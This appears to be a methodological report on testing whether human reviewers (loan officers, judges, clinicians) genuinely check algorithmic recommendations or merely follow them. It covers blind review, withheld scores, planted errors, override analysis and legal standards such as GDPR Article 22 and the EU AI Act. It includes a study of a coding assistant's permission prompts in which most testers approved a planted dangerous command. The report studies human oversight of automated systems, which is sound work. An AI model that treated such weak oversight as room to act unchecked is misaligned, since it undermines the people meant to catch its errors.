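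These figures assume that the blind reviewers judge as the original officers would have without the score. Reviewers may be careless if they know their decision won't count, or unusually thorough if they feel watched. They may also lack information the officers had, such as what the applicant said in an interview, or guess the recommendation from something left in the file. Even if the figures are right on average, a disagreement on one file doesn't show that the first officer followed the score, because two careful officers can disagree.

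#### Record a first judgement from the same person

Recording the same person's decision before and after they see the advice avoids using one officer's decisions as a stand-in for another's. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* did this with clinicians diagnosing ear conditions from images. In 499 of 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, and the clinician switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these (79%). Professors switched less often (66%) than senior residents (84%). Following the advice was usually sensible, since the final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they switched.

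In 33 cases, clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with their first answer. Some people may change their answer just because they look again, so the design needs a comparison group that takes a second look without advice.

Recording a first judgement may also change how people respond to the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on research into AI explanations in medicine, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. But *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit from judging first.

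The 48 participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The study calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They were told the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the study fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The judge-first group's unassisted answers did not get significantly worse, so the AI's advice probably caused much of that group's decline. With 24 people in each group and one narrow task, the experiment is too limited to establish whether judging first helps in general, but it does show that people can record an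 independent view and then abandon it for bad advice.

### Withhold the score at random

Hiding the score in a random sample of live cases shows more reliably what approvers would do without it. The software still calculates and stores the recommendation, so the analyst can measure agreement in both groups.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial of bail recommendations in Dane County, Wisconsin, mentioned in the previous section. Court staff calculated risk scores and a recommendation for every case, but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which numbers were pending, so prosecutors could not steer cases into one group. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* compares the same judge's decisions with the recommendations.

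| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

The number of signature bonds was identical, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the scores had little overall effect. But agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and these changes cancelled out in the total. An analyst who compares only approval rates can therefore fail to detect that an approver is following the score.

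If the judge never did the opposite of the advice out of contrariness, about 93% of the agreements would have happened anyway. Without that assumption, the judge could have yielded to the advice in 5.6% to 30.1% of cases, ignoring sampling error.

The printout in the trial also included the arrested person's age and criminal history, so the judge may have responded to those facts instead of the recommendation. A lender that wants to isolate the effect of the recommendation should leave the rest of the screen unchanged. It should also prevent officers from looking up a hidden score or asking a colleague for it, because either would make the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller.

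### Allow for effects that change with exposure

A model can influence a decision even when its score is hidden, if the approver has learned its scoring patterns from hundreds of earlier cases. Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects of repeated exposure. They define these effects for the people the decisions concern, such as patients, but the same comparisons work for approvers' agreement with the model. The following figures for the twelfth month of a trial are invented.

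| Officers' experience | Agreement in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never saw recommendations | 86% |
| Saw them for the first time in month 12 | 90% |
| Saw them from the start | 97% |
| Saw them for 11 months, then lost them | 92% |

The *global* effect is the difference between officers who always saw recommendations and those who never did, 97 − 86 = 11 percentage points. It is the sum of an *immediate* effect of 4 points, from seeing a recommendation for the first time, and a *habituation* effect of 7 points, from getting used to them. The *skilling* effect is what remains after officers lose access to recommendations. Here it is 6 points, which means the officers have learned to judge more like the model.

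A trial that hides the score case by case, as in Dane County, would probably underestimate the global effect at this lender. If the lender's officers agreed with 97% of the visible recommendations and 92% of the hidden ones, the estimate would be 5 percentage points instead of 11. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no effect, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have lacked the power to detect one.

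Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to measure all four effects. It randomises officers instead of cases. Some officers always see recommendations, some never do, some start seeing them at staggered dates, and others stop at staggered dates. The design assumes that officers do not influence one another, which may be unrealistic in a shared office. It also needs many officers. With only 20, each group would be so small that one unusually strict officer could distort the result, and a case-by-case trial might be better if officers' habits seem stable.

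### Choose at random between equally accurate models

If two models are about equally accurate but sometimes disagree, the organisation can calculate both scores for each case and display one at random. Approvers then see a score for every case, and only its value varies, so this design is better than withholding scores for testing whether a *different* recommendation would have changed the decision.

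The admissions experiment described at the start used this design for 19,545 applications. The two models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and showing the higher score had almost no effect on average. Lee and colleagues also checked whether the effect grew with the gap between the scores, as it should if officers followed the scores.

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score (points) |
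|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 |

These figures combine both directions of disagreement and include a correction to a reversed sign in the published breakdown for applicants whom the first model scored higher. The effects for gaps of three and five would each be statistically significant alone, but they have opposite signs, and the effect does not increase steadily with the gap.

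Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak average effect. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a difference of a point or two as noise. In the second case, they might still have responded to a much larger difference or to an explicit "refuse".

A lender can learn about the recommendation's effect only from applications that one model would approve and the other would refuse. If about half of these applicants get a loan, the lender needs roughly 784 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 percentage points. If the models disagree on 10% of applications, the lender would have to process about 7,800 to find that many. The result would apply only to applicants on whom the models disagree.

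The main ethical advantage is that nobody receives a score from a model known to be worse. Some applicants still get the less favourable of two defensible scores by chance, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this had real consequences for those applicants. Before starting, an organisation should check that neither model is much harsher on a particular group.

### Plant errors and count how many approvers catch

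The most direct test is to give approvers a recommendation that is clearly wrong, such as "approve" for an applicant with no income and large debts. An approver who refuses the loan has not followed the recommendation in that case. The organisation controls when the errors appear and how obvious they are, so it doesn't have to wait for the model to make a suitable error.

Suppose officers catch 10 of 50 planted errors. The observed rate is 20%, but with so few errors the true rate is uncertain. The *Wilson interval*, which suits small samples, gives 95% limits of

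[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* = 0.2, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96. This comes to (0.238 ± 0.117)/1.077, or about 11% to 33%. Narrowing the range to about five points either side would take roughly 246 planted errors. If the 50 errors go to 20 officers, most officers see two or three, which is far too few to judge anyone individually. An officer who misses both of two errors could still have a true catch rate of up to 78%.

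#### Missing an error is weaker evidence than catching one

An approver who accepts a planted error may have made the same mistake independently. To measure how often this happens, the analyst can give the same files to other approvers without the recommendation. If approvers who saw the wrong recommendation accepted it in 40 of 50 files, and those who didn't see it made the same mistake in 12 of 50, then the recommendation accounts for about 28 of the 40.

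*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how large this correction can be, using errors the AI made by itself. When physicians saw a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). Counting all 29 matches as following would have exaggerated the AI's influence, perhaps greatly.

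The correction matters less if the error is so obvious that hardly anyone would make it unaided. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

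Approvers can also keep trusting a model after seeing evidence that it is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians kept trusting the classification even though they saw how each patient responded and could have learned that it was useless. A lender might plant a consistent error, such as marking down one harmless type of business, to see whether officers notice the pattern.

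#### An example from software

Anthropic, an AI company, ran a planted-error test with its coding assistant, which asks users for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

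Each tester saw only one planted error, so nobody could learn from an earlier one what to look for. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% might reflect fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check. A permission prompt also differs from a scored loan application because it doesn't present evidence for and against approval.

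#### Protect real applicants

The coding test was safe because it changed only the text on the screen, and approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command. A lender likewise needs to keep an officer's click during a test from affecting a real loan. The safest method is to use fictional applications, or closed ones with the identifying details changed, so that no real person is waiting for a decision.

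Fictional files may be easy to spot if officers normally phone applicants or check outside records. If the lender decides to plant errors in live applications instead, it should have safeguards in place first:

- The software holds every planted case before it sends a letter, pays out money or reports anything to a credit agency.
- A second officer, who sees the correct recommendation and knows about the test, makes the real decision.
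- The hold is short enough that the applicant doesn't lose a house purchase or a supplier's offer because of it.
- The log marks planted cases, so that nobody later uses them to train a model or calculate ordinary override rates.
- Somebody independent of the test can stop it if a planted error gets through.

The lender should plant errors in both directions, because officers may catch a wrong "approve" more often than a wrong "refuse". Live tests of wrong refusals are hard to justify when fictional files would work, because an applicant loses a loan they should have had if the safeguards fail to catch the error.

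#### Approvers learn to expect tests

Once officers know that some recommendations are deliberately wrong, they may read files more carefully. This may be good for applicants, but the catch rate will then overstate how carefully officers worked before. Telling staff that tests will occur, without saying when or in what form, is fairer than complete secrecy and affects the result less than announcing a date. In the coding experiment, the testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour.

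The frequency of the planted errors also matters. Fifty among 10,000 applications will attract much less attention than 50 among 200, where one recommendation in four would be wrong. Frequent errors can also make officers distrust a good model and override its correct recommendations, which harms ordinary applicants. The analyst can check for this by comparing override rates on ordinary applications before and during the test. If the rate rises from 3% to 6%, the test has changed the behaviour it was supposed to measure, and the lender should space the errors further apart or pause the test.

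## Examine the overrides, review times and written reasons

Officers at the lender with 97.1% agreement overrode the recommendation 58 times in 2,000 decisions. Unlike planted errors, these files show where officers depart from the model's ordinary advice. Some overrides may reflect a careful reading of the file and others may be slips, prejudice or an attempt to look independent, but they all count equally in the override rate.

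### Tell a considered override from a slip

The analyst can first check whether recorded facts explain the overrides, as the fraud notes did for 24 of the 28 refusals against advice, and then whether the model already had those facts. If officers refuse applicants with arrears, and the model has already lowered those applicants' scores for them, the officers may be counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar mistake among radiologists, who treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent evidence. The radiologists also gave the prediction too little weight. Seeing it did not improve their performance on average, but receiving information that the AI lacked did. An override based on information the model never received is therefore more promising than one based on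 the model's own inputs.

If no recorded fact explains an override, the analyst can have other officers make a blind second decision. They review the 58 overridden files mixed with 58 others that had similar scores but where the officer accepted the recommendation. Suppose they depart from the hidden recommendation in 35 of the overridden files (60%) and eight of the others (14%). If the overrides had been random slips, the two shares would be about equal, so many of these overrides must have a basis in the files. The 23 that nobody repeated may still be sound, for example if the first officer had interviewed the applicant. Colleagues can also share a prejudice, so their agreement doesn't prove that an override was right.

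To look for prejudice, the analyst separates overrides by direction and compares groups of applicants who had the same recommendation and similar scores. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges in Kentucky overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased racial disparities. In Pennsylvania, however, staff who screened reports of child neglect reduced a disparity that the algorithm would have produced. Although the Kentucky judges applied the recommendations unevenly, the recommendations did affect their decisions. Albright found this by studying a period when the recommendations changed but the underlying predictions did not.

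### A refused loan never shows whether it would have been repaid

The best evidence about an override is what happened afterwards, but half of that evidence is missing. Suppose that of the 30 applicants whom officers approved against the model's advice, six default. If the model had predicted a 30% default rate for this group, we would expect nine defaults. Six is better, but luck alone would produce six or fewer defaults about 16% of the time.

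The 28 applicants whom officers refused against the model's advice never got a loan, so no one knows whether they would have defaulted. If an override counts as right when an approved borrower repays or a refused applicant would have defaulted, officers were right in at least 24 and at most 52 of the 58 cases (41% to 90%). The repayment records of approved applicants with the same scores should not be used to estimate the missing outcomes, because officers may have refused these 28 for reasons the score does not reflect.

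Economists have found a partial solution that works when cases reach decision-makers more or less at random. Suppose a rota assigns applications to three officers. The table covers only applicants whom the software recommends approving.

| Officer | Share approved | Defaults among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 4.0% |
| Q | 95% | 4.5% |
| R | 99% | 4.9% |

The default rate rises by a tenth of a point for each extra point of approvals. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated default rate of 5.0% if officers approved everyone in this group. Of every 100 such applicants, Officer P approves 90, and 3.6 of them default. The ten P refuses would therefore account for the other 1.4 defaults, a rate of 14%, almost three times the group's average. If P had refused people at random, 5% of the approved borrowers would have defaulted instead of 4%.

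This works only if the officers receive similar applicants and the line continues straight to 100%. With few defaults, the line will also be uncertain. A lender without a rota could approve a small random sample of the loans that officers want to refuse, but this costs money and may leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay. The lender might also find out whether refused applicants repaid a loan from another lender, though this covers only those who got one.

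### Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who do not

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The researchers compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct they estimated would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share. Keeping the share equal matters because judges may override the algorithm only because they are more lenient in general, without disagreeing about who is riskier.

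An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although this figure has a standard error of 14 points. These estimates depend heavily on the method's assumptions. When the researchers allowed for every possible outcome among detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. However, several other ways of drawing the line gave results similar to the main estimate.

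Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the records. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the information the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed this model and the worse judges underperformed it. A lender with enough repayment data could run the same test on its loan officers. An officer who outperforms a model trained to imitate them is probably adding useful information, while one who underperforms it is probably adding noise.

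The worse judges gave more weight to an out-of-state address, which was not particularly predictive of misconduct. After they heard that a defendant in an unrelated case had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rates fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. The better judges showed no such drop. A lender could similarly check whether an officer refuses more applicants after one of their borrowers defaults.

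#### Departures can serve another aim

Overrides are harder to judge in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges systematically departed from an algorithm's recommendations in ways that suggested they had other objectives. Introducing the algorithm did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Their 2019 working paper of the same title reports that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy.

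*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists age, marital status, employment and race as robust predictors of these departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences. Black defendants received longer sentences, which the reviewers think may reflect bias.

An override that recorded facts predict well can therefore be mercy or discrimination, and statistics alone can't show which. The law allowed the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so misconduct was a fair measure of their overrides. Sentencing judges may consider factors besides reoffending. Before a lender judges its officers' overrides by defaults, it should find out whether officers may consider anything besides repayment.

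#### Override rates from the field

Published override rates vary widely. The figures for Virginia come from *Risk Assessment as Policy*, those for Catalonia from *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, and those for essay marking from the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026).

| Setting | Recommendation | Overridden |
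|---|---|---|
| Bail, large US city | release | 12% |
| | detain | 54% |
| Bail, one judge in Dane County | all, when shown | 24.5% |
| Sentencing, Virginia | divert from prison | 57% |
| | do not divert | 27% |
| Prisoners' risk of reoffending, Catalonia | all | 3.2% |
| Rubric judgements on students' essays | all | 12% |

Only the bail figures are roughly comparable, although one algorithm recommended release or detention and the other recommended cash bail or release without a deposit. The large city's combined rate was 18%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe overrides in the bail and sentencing studies as frequent but give no range. They report that the judge in the Dane County trial followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but that figure matches how often the judge agreed with the recommendation without seeing it.

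Approvers may also override one kind of recommendation more often partly because it proposes the less common outcome. Judges in the large city released 83% of defendants. A judge who ignored the algorithm and released 83% of people at random would override 17% of recommendations to release and 83% of recommendations to detain. The actual rates were lower, at 12% and 54%, but judges still overrode recommendations to detain more often.

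A low override rate can also have several explanations. In Catalonia, prison staff see the system's assessment and then press one button to validate it or another to modify it, so they never have to state their own view. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that US immigration officers almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain someone, and suggests they may have lacked the independence to do so.

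### People may leave the worst recommendations alone

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people intervened least when the advice was worst. Participants in their online experiment predicted US students' percentile ranks in a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. A recommendation from a statistical model or another person was already filled in on the screen, and 184 of the 292 participants could change it.

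| Recommendation | Share changed | Average change, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller error | 64% | 11.3 percentiles |
| Error of 26 percentiles or more | 60% | 9.6 percentiles |

Predictions from participants who could change the recommendation were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those who had to accept it. The difference is small but statistically significant. The participants who could make changes did so for 63% of the recommendations, so they were not merely approving them, but their changes made the predictions slightly worse.

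The participants may have had no way of knowing which recommendations were badly wrong, so I would not conclude that they were careless about large errors. They saw only the same nine facts as the model, and its recommendation was furthest from the truth for students whose results were unusual for their background. A loan officer who has interviewed the applicant or seen a payslip has a better chance of spotting a large error.

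In an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each teacher an exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were correct, so the error in the mark was easy to see. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too generous. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to an AI or a human colleague, then asked each teacher what mark they would give.

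When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased that distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval from −0.6 to 0.4 points). A direct comparison found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

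This is a reason for a lender to examine wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, because officers may be slower to correct a machine that is too strict. The label also accounts for only part of the recommendation's effect. Teachers in both groups saw a 5, and many may have stayed close to it regardless of who they thought had given it.

### Separate reading from waiting

Logs often record when a case arrived and when somebody decided it, but the time between the two is mostly queueing. In the invented log from earlier, application 1 arrived 74 minutes before officer 17 approved it, but the officer opened the file only a minute before approving it.

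Even the time between opening a file and deciding can be a poor measure of deliberation. An officer may open a file, go to lunch and approve it an hour later, so the analyst should subtract periods when the screen was locked or idle. If overriding requires a written explanation, timing should stop when the officer opens that form, or typing will count as deliberation. The recorded step may also come after the real decision. In the bail study, hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, but judges had usually decided beforehand from a written report, so timing the hearings would have measured how long it took to announce the decisions.

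Average review time is weak evidence by itself, because an experienced officer can settle an easy case quickly. A more useful test is whether an officer spends longer on hard cases.

| Officer | Cases | Median active time | Opened the bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | clear | 40 seconds | 20% |
| E | borderline | 5 minutes | 90% |
| F | clear | 45 seconds | 15% |
| F | borderline | 50 seconds | 15% |

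If nine cases in ten are clear, both officers have a median review time of under a minute overall. Only comparing clear cases with borderline ones shows that E slows down and looks for evidence when a case is difficult. The analyst should identify borderline cases by conflicting documents or disagreement among blind reviewers rather than by closeness to the threshold alone, because an officer might hesitate over a 601 just from seeing the number. It also helps to compare files of similar length.

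F may still be a skilled reader who knows where to look. To find out, the analyst can give the files F decided quickly to colleagues who have plenty of time and cannot see the score. If they agree with F on borderline files as often as they agree with slower officers, F's speed is not a problem. If F also catches planted errors at that speed, that would be further evidence of skill.

Records of which documents an officer opened don't fully show what the officer read. An officer may open a statement without reading it, and one who never opens it may have seen a paper copy or a summary on the main screen. But if the statement exists only in the logged system and the officer didn't open it before deciding, its contents can't have directly influenced the decision. Logs support few other firm conclusions about what an officer did not consider.

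The same events can show whether the recommendation affects how closely officers check an application. Suppose officers open the bank statement for 80% of applicants who score 595–599, whom the software recommends refusing, and for 25% of those who score 600–604, whom it recommends approving. These applicants are nearly alike, so the recommendation probably explains the difference. Officers who work this way may override a fair number of recommended refusals while following almost every recommended approval.

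### Why written reasons may not reveal reliance on the score

Many organisations ask officers to explain their decisions, but an explanation that never mentions the score is weak evidence of independent judgement. An officer who has already accepted the model's recommendation to refuse can nearly always find something in the file to justify it, and may do so sincerely. The software may also display the main factors behind the score, which the officer can copy into the explanation. If only overrides need a reason, the log contains no explanation for decisions that agree with the model, which are the ones most in doubt.

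People often gave unreliable accounts of their reasons before AI arrived. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In US trademark cases, courts said they applied tests with up to thirteen factors, but two of these seemed to decide the outcome. Such studies face the same confounding as a loan log, but they show that the factors people list may not be the ones that affected their decision.

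Reviewers' attitudes toward AI are also a poor guide to whether they defer to it. The Greek teachers rated their willingness to let AI grade students at −1.0 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5, yet they corrected harsh marks less when the marks were labelled as coming from AI.

Stated reasons can still be informative. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the bail judges, the worse-performing ones said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. These answers fitted the patterns in the court data.

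An analyst can test a written reason against other decisions. Suppose officers explain 40 refusals by the applicant's "short trading history", and the software had recommended refusal in all 40. If officers approved 95% of applicants with equally short histories when the software recommended approval, a short history alone can't explain the refusals. The recommendation may have made the difference, or the refused files may have had another weakness. A reason is more convincing if it names a fact the model did not have, such as a cancelled contract, and the log shows that the officer opened the relevant document before deciding. It would be more convincing still if the officer recorded it before seeing the score.

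### Override targets and signs that are hard to fake

Setting a target for overrides, such as 5% of recommendations, does not necessarily improve decisions in an organisation worried about copying. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which the managers who most often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees.

A target for overrides also changes which cases officers override. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models the opposite policy, a limit on overrides. A caseworker with one override left and two cases to go should use it on the first case only if the benefit is at least as large as the average benefit expected from the second. Whether a case gets an override therefore depends partly on when it arrives. Timing also matters under a target, because an officer who is short of it on the last day of the month has a reason to override cases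 even when doing so has no benefit.

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where departures from the usual assignment rule peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, and rose when housing places became available. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern, and the "rule" was a decision tree that the researchers had fitted to the data, not advice that caseworkers saw. But the same check would suit a lender that sets a target for overrides. A burst of overrides just before each deadline, unrelated to the applicants, would suggest that officers are filling a quota.

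At the lender with 58 overrides in 2,000 decisions, a 5% override target would require another 42. The safest way for officers to add them is to refuse applicants who score just above the threshold, because nobody can prove a refusal wrong when the loan is never made. If 5% of those applicants would have defaulted, about 40 of the 42 would be refused a loan that they would have repaid.

Officers can fake most single signs of care. They can leave a file open while doing something else, click through every document or paste in a standard reason. It is harder to fake a combination in which:

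- the reason names a fact that the model lacked, in a document the officer opened before deciding;
- a randomly chosen colleague, who sees neither the reason nor the score, reaches the same decision;
- approvals against advice are repaid more often than the model predicted.

An officer doesn't know in advance which files a colleague will review or which borrowers will repay. To do well on both checks, the officer has to find cases in which the recommendation is wrong, which takes the same work as a genuine review. Refusals have no repayment record, so checking them depends more on the colleague's blind review, and the lender should have a larger share of them reviewed this way.

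The lender should also apply the first two checks to a sample of decisions that matched the recommendation, because approvers can review a case carefully and still agree with it, as they did for the 76 loans approved despite a fraud note.

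## Decide what the result shows under the law

Evidence about overrides and blind reviews can matter much more under one law than another. Some laws apply only when no person plays a real part in a decision, while others apply once a score has more than a trivial effect on it.

| Rule | Legal question | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did automated processing alone produce the decision? | Whether anything besides the score affects outcomes, and whether officers can change them |
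| SCHUFA judgment | Does the lender draw strongly on another company's score? | How often low scores end in refusal, and whether the score causes those refusals |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Was there meaningful human involvement? | What the officer examined, and how far the score determined the outcome |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can people oversee the system effectively? | Planted errors, screen design and training |
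| Colorado | Was the score more than a minor factor, and did it affect the outcome? | Who saw the score, trials that withhold it, and proof of independent review |
| California | Did the system decide without human involvement? | What the reviewer understood, analysed and had the power to change |

### European rules on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. The GDPR protects individuals, so it covers a loan application from a sole trader but generally not one from a limited company.

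Of the earlier terms, "merely following" is the closest to the legal standard because of the word "solely". Under the EU guidelines that the Spanish authority quotes, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An officer who copies every recommendation fails this test, but one who agrees with every recommendation after reading each file can pass it.

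Article 22 applies to each decision separately, but a statistical test describes a group of decisions. At the lender with 97.1% agreement, officers investigated fraud notes on 100 of the 1,400 loans that the software recommended approving. This is good evidence of human involvement in those 100 decisions, but it doesn't show that anyone assessed the other 1,300. An inconclusive log is also difficult to rely on as a defence, because the GDPR requires the organisation to demonstrate that it complies.

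The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sends it to lenders. The Court held that producing this score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, applicants could have been left unprotected, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score. The national court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

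The most relevant figure for this test is therefore the refusal rate among applicants with low scores, not the overall agreement rate. Officers at the example lender refused 570 of the 600 applicants whom the software recommended refusing, or 95%. If the score came from an outside agency, this would resemble the pattern in *SCHUFA*, although the Court set no percentage. The log alone would not show that officers used the score. But an officer can draw strongly on a score and also consider other facts, so evidence that officers sometimes investigate fraud would not rule out that they draw strongly on the score.

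A lender that builds its own model is responsible for both the score and the decision, so the main question is whether its officers are meaningfully involved.

UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it (Article 22A of the UK GDPR, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025). Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached through *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, which includes credit scoring. Measuring how well the score predicts outcomes can help with this assessment, but it does not prove that officers relied on the profile.

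The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention covers the people who review decisions, the technology they use, the process and its governance. An event log mostly describes the process and contains much less about whether staff understand the model or whether managers support them when they disagree with it.

### The AI Act concerns the ability to oversee

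Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and disregard or override it. The high-risk category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. These requirements were originally to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postpones them to 2 December 2027 for this category.

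Article 14 does not determine who made a particular decision. If a lender's system has clear explanations and a working override button but an officer copies every recommendation, the design could comply with Article 14 while the decisions remain solely automated under the GDPR. If an officer instead decides every case from the paper file because the software is too confusing to use, a person is making the decisions, but the design might not comply with Article 14.

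Overrides in a log show that the software allowed some officers to depart from its advice. If there are none, the override button may not work, or officers may have had no reason to use it. Planting wrong recommendations gives better evidence, because it tests whether officers notice them in their usual working conditions.

### Colorado's presumption of material influence

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act has a much lower threshold. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the governor signed it on 14 May 2026 and that it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The act replaces a broader 2024 law and covers areas such as lending, housing, employment and education.

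The Act applies when an automated output *materially influences* one of these decisions. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), this means the output must be more than a *de minimis* (negligible) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring a person or recommending an action.

In August 2026 the department proposed two possible standards. Under the first, a factor would be de minimis only if its effect was trivial or incidental. A factor with a larger effect would not be de minimis, even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, a factor could be de minimis if independent information played a significantly larger role. A score that changes the decision in a few borderline cases might therefore be more than de minimis under the first standard but not under the second.

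Under both versions, the state would presume material influence if a score or similar output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, and it was consistent with the outcome. An output that screened the information reaching the decision-maker could also qualify. If officers at the example lender saw every recommendation, the presumption would cover 1,942 of the 2,000 loans, but not the 58 overrides.

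#### The condition that outcomes match

The attorney general adopted the final version on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article about recruitment, quotes parts of the adopted text. As quoted, Rule 6.2 applies the presumption if the output includes a score or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The quoted text does not require the outcome to match the score or recommendation.

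An example in Rule 6.3 also suggests that this condition no longer applies. In it, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews candidates and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, whether or not he or she agreed with them. These are extracts from the adopted text, so a lender should check the full version before relying on the change. If the extracts are complete on this point, the presumption would cover all 2,000 loans, including the overrides.

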